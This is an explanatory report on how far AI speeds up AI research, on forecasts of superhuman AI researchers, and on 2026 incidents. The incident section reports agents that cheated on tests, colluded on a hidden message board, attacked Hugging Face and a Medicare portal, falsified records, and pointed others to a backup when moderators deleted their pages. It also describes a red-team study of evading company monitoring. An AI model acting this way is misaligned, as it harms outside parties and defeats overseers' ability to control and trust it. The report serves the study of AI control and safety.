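So even if every line is as useful as before, the larger figure could mean researchers get four or twelve times as much done. To find out which, a company would have to measure how its researchers now spend their time.

### Working backwards from a doubling

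Cotra works backwards, asking how much AI must be speeding up researchers' work if the overall pace of progress has doubled. Training compute did not cause the change, so software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of 2, perhaps by 2.5 to 3. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about AI's share. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or a factor of 4 to 9. The labour speed-up must be even larger after several months at the new pace, because the easier ideas run out sooner. Cotra's rough estimate for it is a factor of 10.

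A tenfold speed-up of this kind is worth much more than ten times as many staff, who would duplicate some of one another's work. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which would be consistent with this figure.

Self-reports have a poor record, though. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower, although, unlike Anthropic's staff, they were new to the tools. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's staff survey on automated research and found that it gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. When staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually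 made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely. The article explains that such a speed-up would mean the company would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings.

Cotra's chain can also start from the lower estimate. Suppose overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's calculation with all developers, and AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. Then AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. If half of past progress came from software, software progress must have sped up by a factor of 1.6, and labour by about 2.6. This is very close to what Kwa had inferred from the code that Anthropic produced in the spring. METR's central estimate requires a much larger effect, which AI could have had by the autumn, since code output had risen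 steeply after the spring. But someone who distrusts that estimate can consistently believe that AI makes researchers two or three times as productive and progress only moderately faster.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The paper also puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices.

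A success rate does not translate directly into a speed-up, because someone has to check which attempts succeeded. Suppose checking takes a fifth as long as doing the task, and the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch. At 23 per cent success, the agent saves the researcher an average of 3 per cent of the original time per task. At 46 per cent, it saves 26 per cent. These assumptions are invented, but they show how AI can write code for years without much effect on the pace of research and then begin to matter within months. They also show how uneven ability limits the overall saving, since the same researcher would save 59 per cent of the time on the monitoring but only 5 per cent on the serving code.

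Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

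This is the best direct evidence that having AI write most of the code need not change how fast models improve. It does not refute METR's result, since Anthropic may use AI more effectively or have better AI. Google DeepMind also measured itself, using an index that outsiders cannot inspect.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). He meant AI helping to build its successors, which is closer to Ord's broad definition of the term than to Anthropic's. His statement and the report's can both be true. With diminishing returns, a laboratory might need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate, so AI could account for much of the progress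 without speeding it up. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been less precise in an interview than the report was.

### Research that nobody can grade automatically

Research judgement is the largest gap in all these figures. Anthropic said in April that the gains were mainly in carrying out engineering work, and METR still found in the autumn that AI could not on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic, however, described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

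In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

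Epoch studies the AI industry, so its tasks may be a poor guide to the work of designing a training run. But METR had noticed a similar weakness in technical work. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but did not have enough hard tasks to find the limits of its abilities. A November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

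A model that cannot tell good findings from poor ones can still save researchers a lot of time if a person chooses the questions and judges the answers. This weakness would be far more serious without people in the loop, because the model's bias toward its own work would determine what went into its successor.

### A speed-up that may not sustain itself

The findings from Anthropic and OpenAI are consistent with AI doing part of the research and people doing the rest, probably with a measurable effect on the pace of progress. In the growth model, a self-sustaining loop requires progress to keep accelerating with no increase in staff or chips, and nobody has observed a company under those conditions. Kwa estimates that the computing power available for research triples every year, which would multiply effective research input by about 1.6 a year even if AI's help stayed constant. METR ruled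 out computing power as the cause of the acceleration, but Anthropic might not have kept the faster pace if its supply of chips had stopped growing.

Diminishing returns make this harder to judge, since even a steady doubling requires AI that keeps getting better at research. The pace can rise again only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the work. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent this, but the details are redacted.

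Cunningham and colleagues' test, which requires each point on the Epoch index to raise research effort by about 15 per cent, can be roughly applied to the newer figures. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring and about a twelvefold gain in the autumn. That threefold increase would pass the test only if the models had gained no more than about eight points in between. The increase would also have to be real, which is uncertain because both figures are self-reports.

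### From METR's estimate to a date

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. On 10 November its members published a new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), and warned that they had hurried and might have made modelling errors. From METR's two numbers, they estimated that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. If 80 per cent of a doubling is due to AI, compounding gives a speed-up of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and addition gives 1.8.

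The same calculation on METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4, and the 1.4-fold estimate for all developers gives 1.3. The difference matters because 1.3 is within what Greenblatt had expected for the year, while 1.7 astonished the group. The group's most aggressive model-based forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 at under 4 per cent.

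The group tries to predict when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

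They reached these dates by comparing several methods.

| Method | What it extends into the future | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace at which AI improves at judging what research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | Gains in productivity reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does or leads | Late 2027 |
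| Speed-up per index point | How much more each extra point on the Epoch index helps research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | An explosion driven by software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only those simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Nearly all rely on METR's estimate, information from Anthropic, or both. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its staff overrate AI's help, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

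The group's model treats research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, as the last major obstacle to full automation. Its simplest method assumes that AI's taste keeps improving linearly at the recent faster rate. This is cautious in that it assumes no further acceleration, but the method also depends on an estimate of AI's current taste. In the typical filtered simulation, AI's taste already equalled a median researcher's in September 2026. Epoch's models reused old ideas and missed the key findings, so they seem to fall short of that level. If AI's taste is lower than the simulation assumes, AI will take longer to reach the level needed for full automation.

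Extrapolating from the productivity reports gives the latest of the dates. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential curve may be too conservative, because it leaves out the effect of automation on the pace of progress, but they accept that staff may exaggerate in their reports. The first error would make the estimated date too late and the second would make it too early, and nobody knows which is larger.

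For the third method, Anthropic had published a graph of how much of its research AI does. The company estimated in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced those ratings, which is a weakness if models overrate their own work, as Epoch found. The projected dates also depend on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1 to 26 per cent would reach 50 per cent in February 2027 and 100 per cent a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, of the kind economists use for the spread of new technologies, would have passed 50 per cent in October 2026 and would reach 99 per cent in June 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last few tasks, such as deciding what the next model should be, are much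 harder than the first.

The method that measures the speed-up per index point gives two dates because nobody knows how much AI was helping a year earlier. The date is December 2027 if staff reports from that time are right, and July if AI was giving no meaningful help then, because its contribution would have grown faster. The date from Davidson's model assumes that software improvements can sustain an explosion without more chips, which sceptics dispute.

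The earliest date comes from the group's full model. Lifland and colleagues ran it with its existing assumptions and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Such futures were rare, so the ones they kept tended to have extreme settings. The group could see this when it also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, which made the forecast later. Growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but the typical simulation kept under the November condition alone had grown even faster.

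A forecaster who trusted the original model would also have doubted METR's estimate more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a speed-up this large was 4 per cent before METR's report. Suppose also that METR had a 60 per cent chance of reporting something like 1.7 if the speed-up was that large, and a 10 per cent chance if it was smaller. The report would then raise the 4 per cent to 20 per cent. The group changed its forecast much more than that because it concluded that its model had been wrong, and it began looking for the reasons, without reaching firm conclusions. That is a fair response, since the 4 per cent also came from uncertain assumptions. The forecast now rests mostly on METR's judgement, and on evidence that the forecasters could not see either.

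The projection for 2027 depends heavily on the November 2026 figure. AI's contribution above the normal pace rose from 0.2 in May 2026 to 0.7 in November, for a total speed-up of 1.7. If the contribution grows by the same amount over the next six months, the speed-up in May 2027 will be 2.2, and if it grows by the same proportion, the speed-up will be about 3.5. If the November speed-up was instead 1.3, as in METR's calculation for all developers, the same two methods give 1.4 and 1.45. With this lower figure, the choice of method hardly matters, and the trend gives little reason to expect a superhuman researcher in 2027.

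### Forecasts that keep moving

The group's dates had already moved several times. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the AI takeover of research that the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Yet in November they judged the AI-driven speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be right if AI at its present level helps with research more than they had expected. Otherwise, the speed-up estimate they took from METR is too high.

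*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) covers an earlier milestone, the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data on the length of tasks AI can complete and partly because of a change in judgement. Kokotajlo had thought that coding AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, at 80 per cent reliability, but reduced this to one year after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

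Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged in August that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any does. They therefore added two other measures, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers and the revenue of AI companies, and their dates changed only slightly. Companies can't easily exaggerate their revenue, but Todd shows in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* how it can mislead. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic's tenfold. The total accelerated largely because Anthropic made up a growing share of it.

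The forecasts shifted by more than a year in under three months, mainly because of one document, which suggests that they could move back as quickly if a better measurement gave a lower figure. There is also no broad expert verdict on METR's findings yet, because the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its forecasts on AI research and timelines before the report appeared. Lifland and colleagues consider their dates firm enough to justify an industry-wide pause, arguing that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher before they build one. The filtered model will be tested sooner than the others, because half of its simulated futures contain a superhuman AI researcher by the end of February 2027.

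## 2026: agents that overstepped their limits without improving themselves

The forecasts of self-improving AI concern 2027 and later. In 2026, AI agents broke into systems belonging to an AI hosting company, several other organisations and the Australian government, without being asked to attack any of them. None of the agents was designing a successor. The incidents are therefore the main evidence that loss of control is the nearer danger, though people disagree about how strongly they support this.

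### METR's test of what agents could get away with

Before most of the incidents became public, METR had studied whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keep working by themselves without anyone at the company having approved them or knowing about them. For example, an agent helping an engineer with an experiment might use the engineer's account to start more agents on unmonitored machines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March.

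Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored the models. METR then asked whether the agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity.

The agents' motive was to finish hard tasks, or to look as if they had, and they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to do so. On hard enough versions of one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts. Extra computing power helps with hard tasks, so an agent could have a reason to take some even if it had no wider ambition. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

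To test what opportunity a hostile Claude would have, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one. Rein disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but could plan in private, which a model usually can't. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also covered the private notes and brainstorming.

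The agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were poor at stealth and strategy. Rein wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models could barely distinguish the effective plans from the ineffective ones.

METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rein estimated that a deeply misaligned Claude would be caught within a few days, or weeks at most. METR expected agents to become substantially harder to shut down in the coming months.

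Rein's estimate is one person's judgement about one company. The companies could redact private information or leave the project unannounced, and METR admits it omitted some unflattering claims it could not solidly defend and did not consider central. Still, the report provided a useful baseline a few months before the largest incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased research model that did most of what followed. The test, ExploitGym, ran in a closed environment with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. To pass a task, an agent had to use a specified flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI says in its report on the incident that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible.

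Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents turned an internal software service into a message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

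Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so instead of simply submitting the answers, they began a large joint effort to fool the grader. In that effort, some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others.

About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about how the grader worked. But the grader they were trying to fool did not exist, because OpenAI was not checking how agents reached their answers. They could have passed by submitting the answers they had on the first day.

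The agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's live service, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face found the intrusion first, through its AI-assisted monitoring. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not yet know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and it announced on 21 July that its models were behind the attack.

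OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June an alert led staff to a message board in the same test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

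Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. The basic facts do not depend on the model's analysis, since OpenAI and Hugging Face each reconstructed the intrusion, but the accounts of why agents joined the attack are less certain.

### Claude in real companies' systems

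After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, dating from January, which it disclosed on 9 September.

In each case, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left the connection open.

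- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site from which programmers download components. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
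- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

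Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue, and that it had behaved recklessly. The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it first seemed, because that model continued the attack in most replays.

Such behaviour was rare. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic searched. Many of the others may never have reached the internet, so the rate among runs that did could be much higher. Even at the lower rate, a million runs would produce more than 40 break-ins.

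### The Medicare portal

In the Australian breach, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

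The agent retrieved public and non-public files, read some of the portal's settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information, or that it had kept access to the server.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message until the following afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Albanese was angry at how long OpenAI had taken to disclose it.

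### How long the failures went unnoticed

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer traced it to its own model | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| First three Claude incidents | From April | Late July | 30 July |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | August | 9 September |

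Some of these delays are far longer than the days or weeks Rein had estimated, but Rein was considering a model trying to do lasting damage inside Anthropic. Such a model would have to take many risky steps, each a chance to catch it. The Claude runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours and had ended long before anyone looked at them. They also took place in tests, which companies had watched less closely than their staff's everyday use of AI. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

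That kind of monitoring works only if the reasoning is visible and honest. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, tested on the Mythos 5 run, missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

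### Why the incidents support the control argument

In theory, an AI needs only a flawed objective, enough skill and enough access to create a control problem. The 2026 incidents met all three conditions. The tests rewarded agents for passing, the agents could find flaws that no person had found, and they had or gained access to systems outside the test. Unlike earlier cases, such as the AI that crashed its own game, these incidents affected outside organisations.

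The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task. Yet over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage joined in.

The incidents give less support to the claim that an AI will try to stay switched on because it can't achieve its goal if it is switched off. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to help the rest. OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to training that had rewarded it. In one training task, an agent broke into the place where the reference answer was stored, copied the answer and received full credit. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

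The incident closest to resisting correction happened on a little-used German programming wiki, which OpenAI's agents had used as another message board for about two months. Fortune (2026) reports that when the site's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, one agent pointed the others to a backup. The moderators were people trying to stop the agents, although they had no authority over them.

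People who consider recursive self-improvement the nearest danger can also cite these incidents. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand most AI research to AI systems, with far too few people to supervise them, just as those systems have started misbehaving. This is a strong argument that self-improvement would make control failures worse, but Piper also accepts that control is already failing while people still direct the research.

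### Containment, persistence and the word "rogue"

Sceptics think the companies' test environments deserve more of the blame. McKerchar, writing for the security firm Sophos, says the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about the attacker, and he says the same of the incidents Anthropic disclosed. Poor containment explains how Claude reached the internet, and Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. In August OpenAI reported a similar mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, according to the news agency AAP.

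Poor containment does not explain what the models did once they were online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model then invented several false identities and used them to try to get malicious code into a public software project. OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw that nobody knew about, which better isolation would have had to guard against. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

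OpenAI puts more weight on persistence. It accepts that its agents were misaligned, but describes an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. The figures fit this explanation well. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

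However, impossible tasks are common in ordinary work. In May, an OpenAI agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open, and it tried to get around the restriction. The Medicare agent sought data that the public could not see. Customers' agents will encounter locked files and missing data every day, and companies train agents to persist because customers want them to finish long jobs. That persistence explains why the agents kept going, but controlling an agent includes getting it to stop at a limit.

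OpenAI's better argument is that its products have protections that the test lacked. In its experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. That may still not be enough when a company runs many agents at once, since in July one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others. If, for example, the protections cut the share of agents that attack outside systems from one in ten to one in a thousand, a company with 30,000 agents would still have about 30 attackers.

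Anthropic found that in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one.

Other critics object to the language. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, but also finds it hard to describe the agents' cooperation without human terms. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, wants to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted.

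They are right that the word suggests a rebellion, and the records do not show one. Anthropic found that Claude never pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, coordinated with other agents or hid its actions. OpenAI's agents did coordinate and falsify records, but almost always to pass a test. These facts weaken the claim that the incidents prove AI systems already want power, but not the control argument, which never required malice and also covers an agent that deletes a family's photographs to free up space.

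Both developers accept that their models were misaligned. Anthropic calls its incidents serious and more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment. The remaining dispute is whether the same behaviour would appear outside unusual tests. The best evidence that it could is the Medicare breach, which arose from a routine research question, although that agent also lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

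### Failures that people could still reverse

People contained all of the 2026 incidents, whereas the older argument was about a failure that nobody could undo. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and two days later it stopped training the model. In Stix and colleagues' terms, the incidents were deviations, or perhaps at worst a mild case of bounded loss of control. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, they were not loss of control, because there was a clear path to regaining control.

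The recovery had some setbacks. The repairs in early July kept the agents off a message board for only about a day after testing resumed. A large share of the agents stopped at the same time on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably ended their runs, so the attack may have faded partly by luck. On 19 July, agents from a different model used material left behind by the first group to regain administrator access at OpenAI. Ten days later, the company found and shut down another version of the research model that it had missed.

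An irreversible failure would require agents that could hide from a determined investigation and survive an attempt to shut them down. In the spring, METR had found them poor at this. The July agents did learn to falsify parts of their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found falsifications in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The ones they found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive an automated grader, and only rarely a person, but the same methods altered records that human investigators later read. If the agents had expected a person to grade them, they might have deceived that person to pass.

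Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the distance to a full AI takeover is closing quickly. Moody quotes Cotra as saying that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" there. There is no scale for checking that figure, and the remaining steps may be much harder than those already taken, since agents would have to outlast a company that knows it is under attack, not just fool a grader that does not exist. But OpenAI took almost two weeks to learn of the incident, even though its agents were hardly trying to hide from people.

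So far, the known harm from these failures is also smaller than the harm from misuse over the same months. The Russian espionage group that used Claude stole identity records in bulk, while OpenAI found no sign that its agent had taken personal information from the Medicare portal. If recoverable harm counts, this is a reason to put misuse first. A new measurement of how well agents can hide from an investigation would be the most useful evidence on irreversible loss of control, and METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026.

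## 2021 to 2026: how experts rank the dangers when asked to compare them

Several research groups have asked experts which dangers from AI worry them most, and the answers conflict. Failures of control ranked highest in a survey of AI safety specialists, automated AI research in a set of interviews, and misuse in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. None of these studies asked people to rank all three dangers on one scale, so the conflict comes largely from differences in who answered and which dangers they could choose from.

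### Explaining a catastrophe that has already happened

In August 2020, 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance received a survey about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Seventy-five answered, and the results appeared in 2021. Respondents had to assume that such a catastrophe had already happened and say how likely each of five explanations was:

- One AI system with hostile goals quickly became capable of dominating the world.
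- Training accidentally produced several AI systems that sought influence, and they failed catastrophically once they were capable enough.
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure, and people permanently lost some influence over the future.
- Humans fought a war that would not have been catastrophic without advances in AI.
- Somebody deliberately misused AI, outside such a war.

Respondents could also assign some of the probability to "other scenarios". The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five explanations, and 20 per cent for "other".

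The averages were this close partly because respondents were unsure and partly because they held strong but different views. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. But 64 per cent gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10 per cent or less, and for each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more.

The even result also depends on how the researchers divided the possibilities. Three of the five explanations are failures of control, and the median respondent gave those three a combined 50 per cent. A single option for loss of control would probably have scored far higher than misuse.

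The survey had no separate option for recursive self-improvement. The closest option was a single AI that quickly becomes dominant, which 69 per cent of respondents thought less likely than they had when they entered the field.

The question also leaves out how likely a catastrophe is and when it might happen. Two people can agree that control failures would cause half of all catastrophes, even if one puts the chance of any catastrophe at 1 per cent and the other at 50 per cent. Both could also expect misuse to cause most of the catastrophes that might happen before 2030.

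### Automated AI research as an amplifier

Researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 were much more concerned about self-improvement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere.

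The interviewer asked whether participants saw any risks from AI systems that automate AI research, or ways such systems would amplify other risks. The interviewer then asked how worried they were about this "compared to other AI risks". Neither question was about which danger will arrive first.

In 18 of the transcripts, participants described automated research as amplifying other risks. One called it "kind of like a superset worry", and another said that it "just speeds up other threat models". In 17, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. In six, they mentioned the concentration of power, since whoever automated research first might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

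A danger that makes other dangers more likely is hard to rank against them. In a hypothetical example, misuse has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and loss of control has a 1 per cent chance. Automated research then doubles both. This adds three percentage points of risk, more than either danger posed before, so automated research could reasonably rank first. But every catastrophe that followed would still be a case of misuse or loss of control, so somebody who classified catastrophes by their immediate cause would never list automated research.

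The figure of 20 out of 25 is also weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found seven of their participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through professional contacts and recommendations. The team looked for dissenters, but even critics who write about intelligence explosions have probably spent more time on them than most researchers have.

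The study's method adds some uncertainty. Only one author developed the themes, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions into categories for its charts. The interviewer also defined the subject broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models. AI at Anthropic and OpenAI already does that in 2026, but full recursive self-improvement (RSI) has not happened. Some participants may have been worried about AI's contributions to development and others about full RSI.

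### Company researchers and academics

In the interviews, most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as the difficulty of having original ideas or recognising good ones, and most of the participants who expressed little concern were academics. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 transcripts include technical doubts about explosive growth.

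The two groups also work in very different settings. All the company researchers said their colleagues regularly discussed self-improvement, and some said their leaders encouraged it. One academic said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Company researchers have better information, because they use unreleased models and have watched earlier objections fail. They may also be less impartial, because people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics have fewer such incentives, but one professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where anyone who does not criticise seems uninformed.

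Later evidence partly supports each side. METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled fits the company researchers' expectations better. But the models that Epoch AI tested in November 2026 still reused old ideas and missed key findings, which is the kind of obstacle the academics had described.

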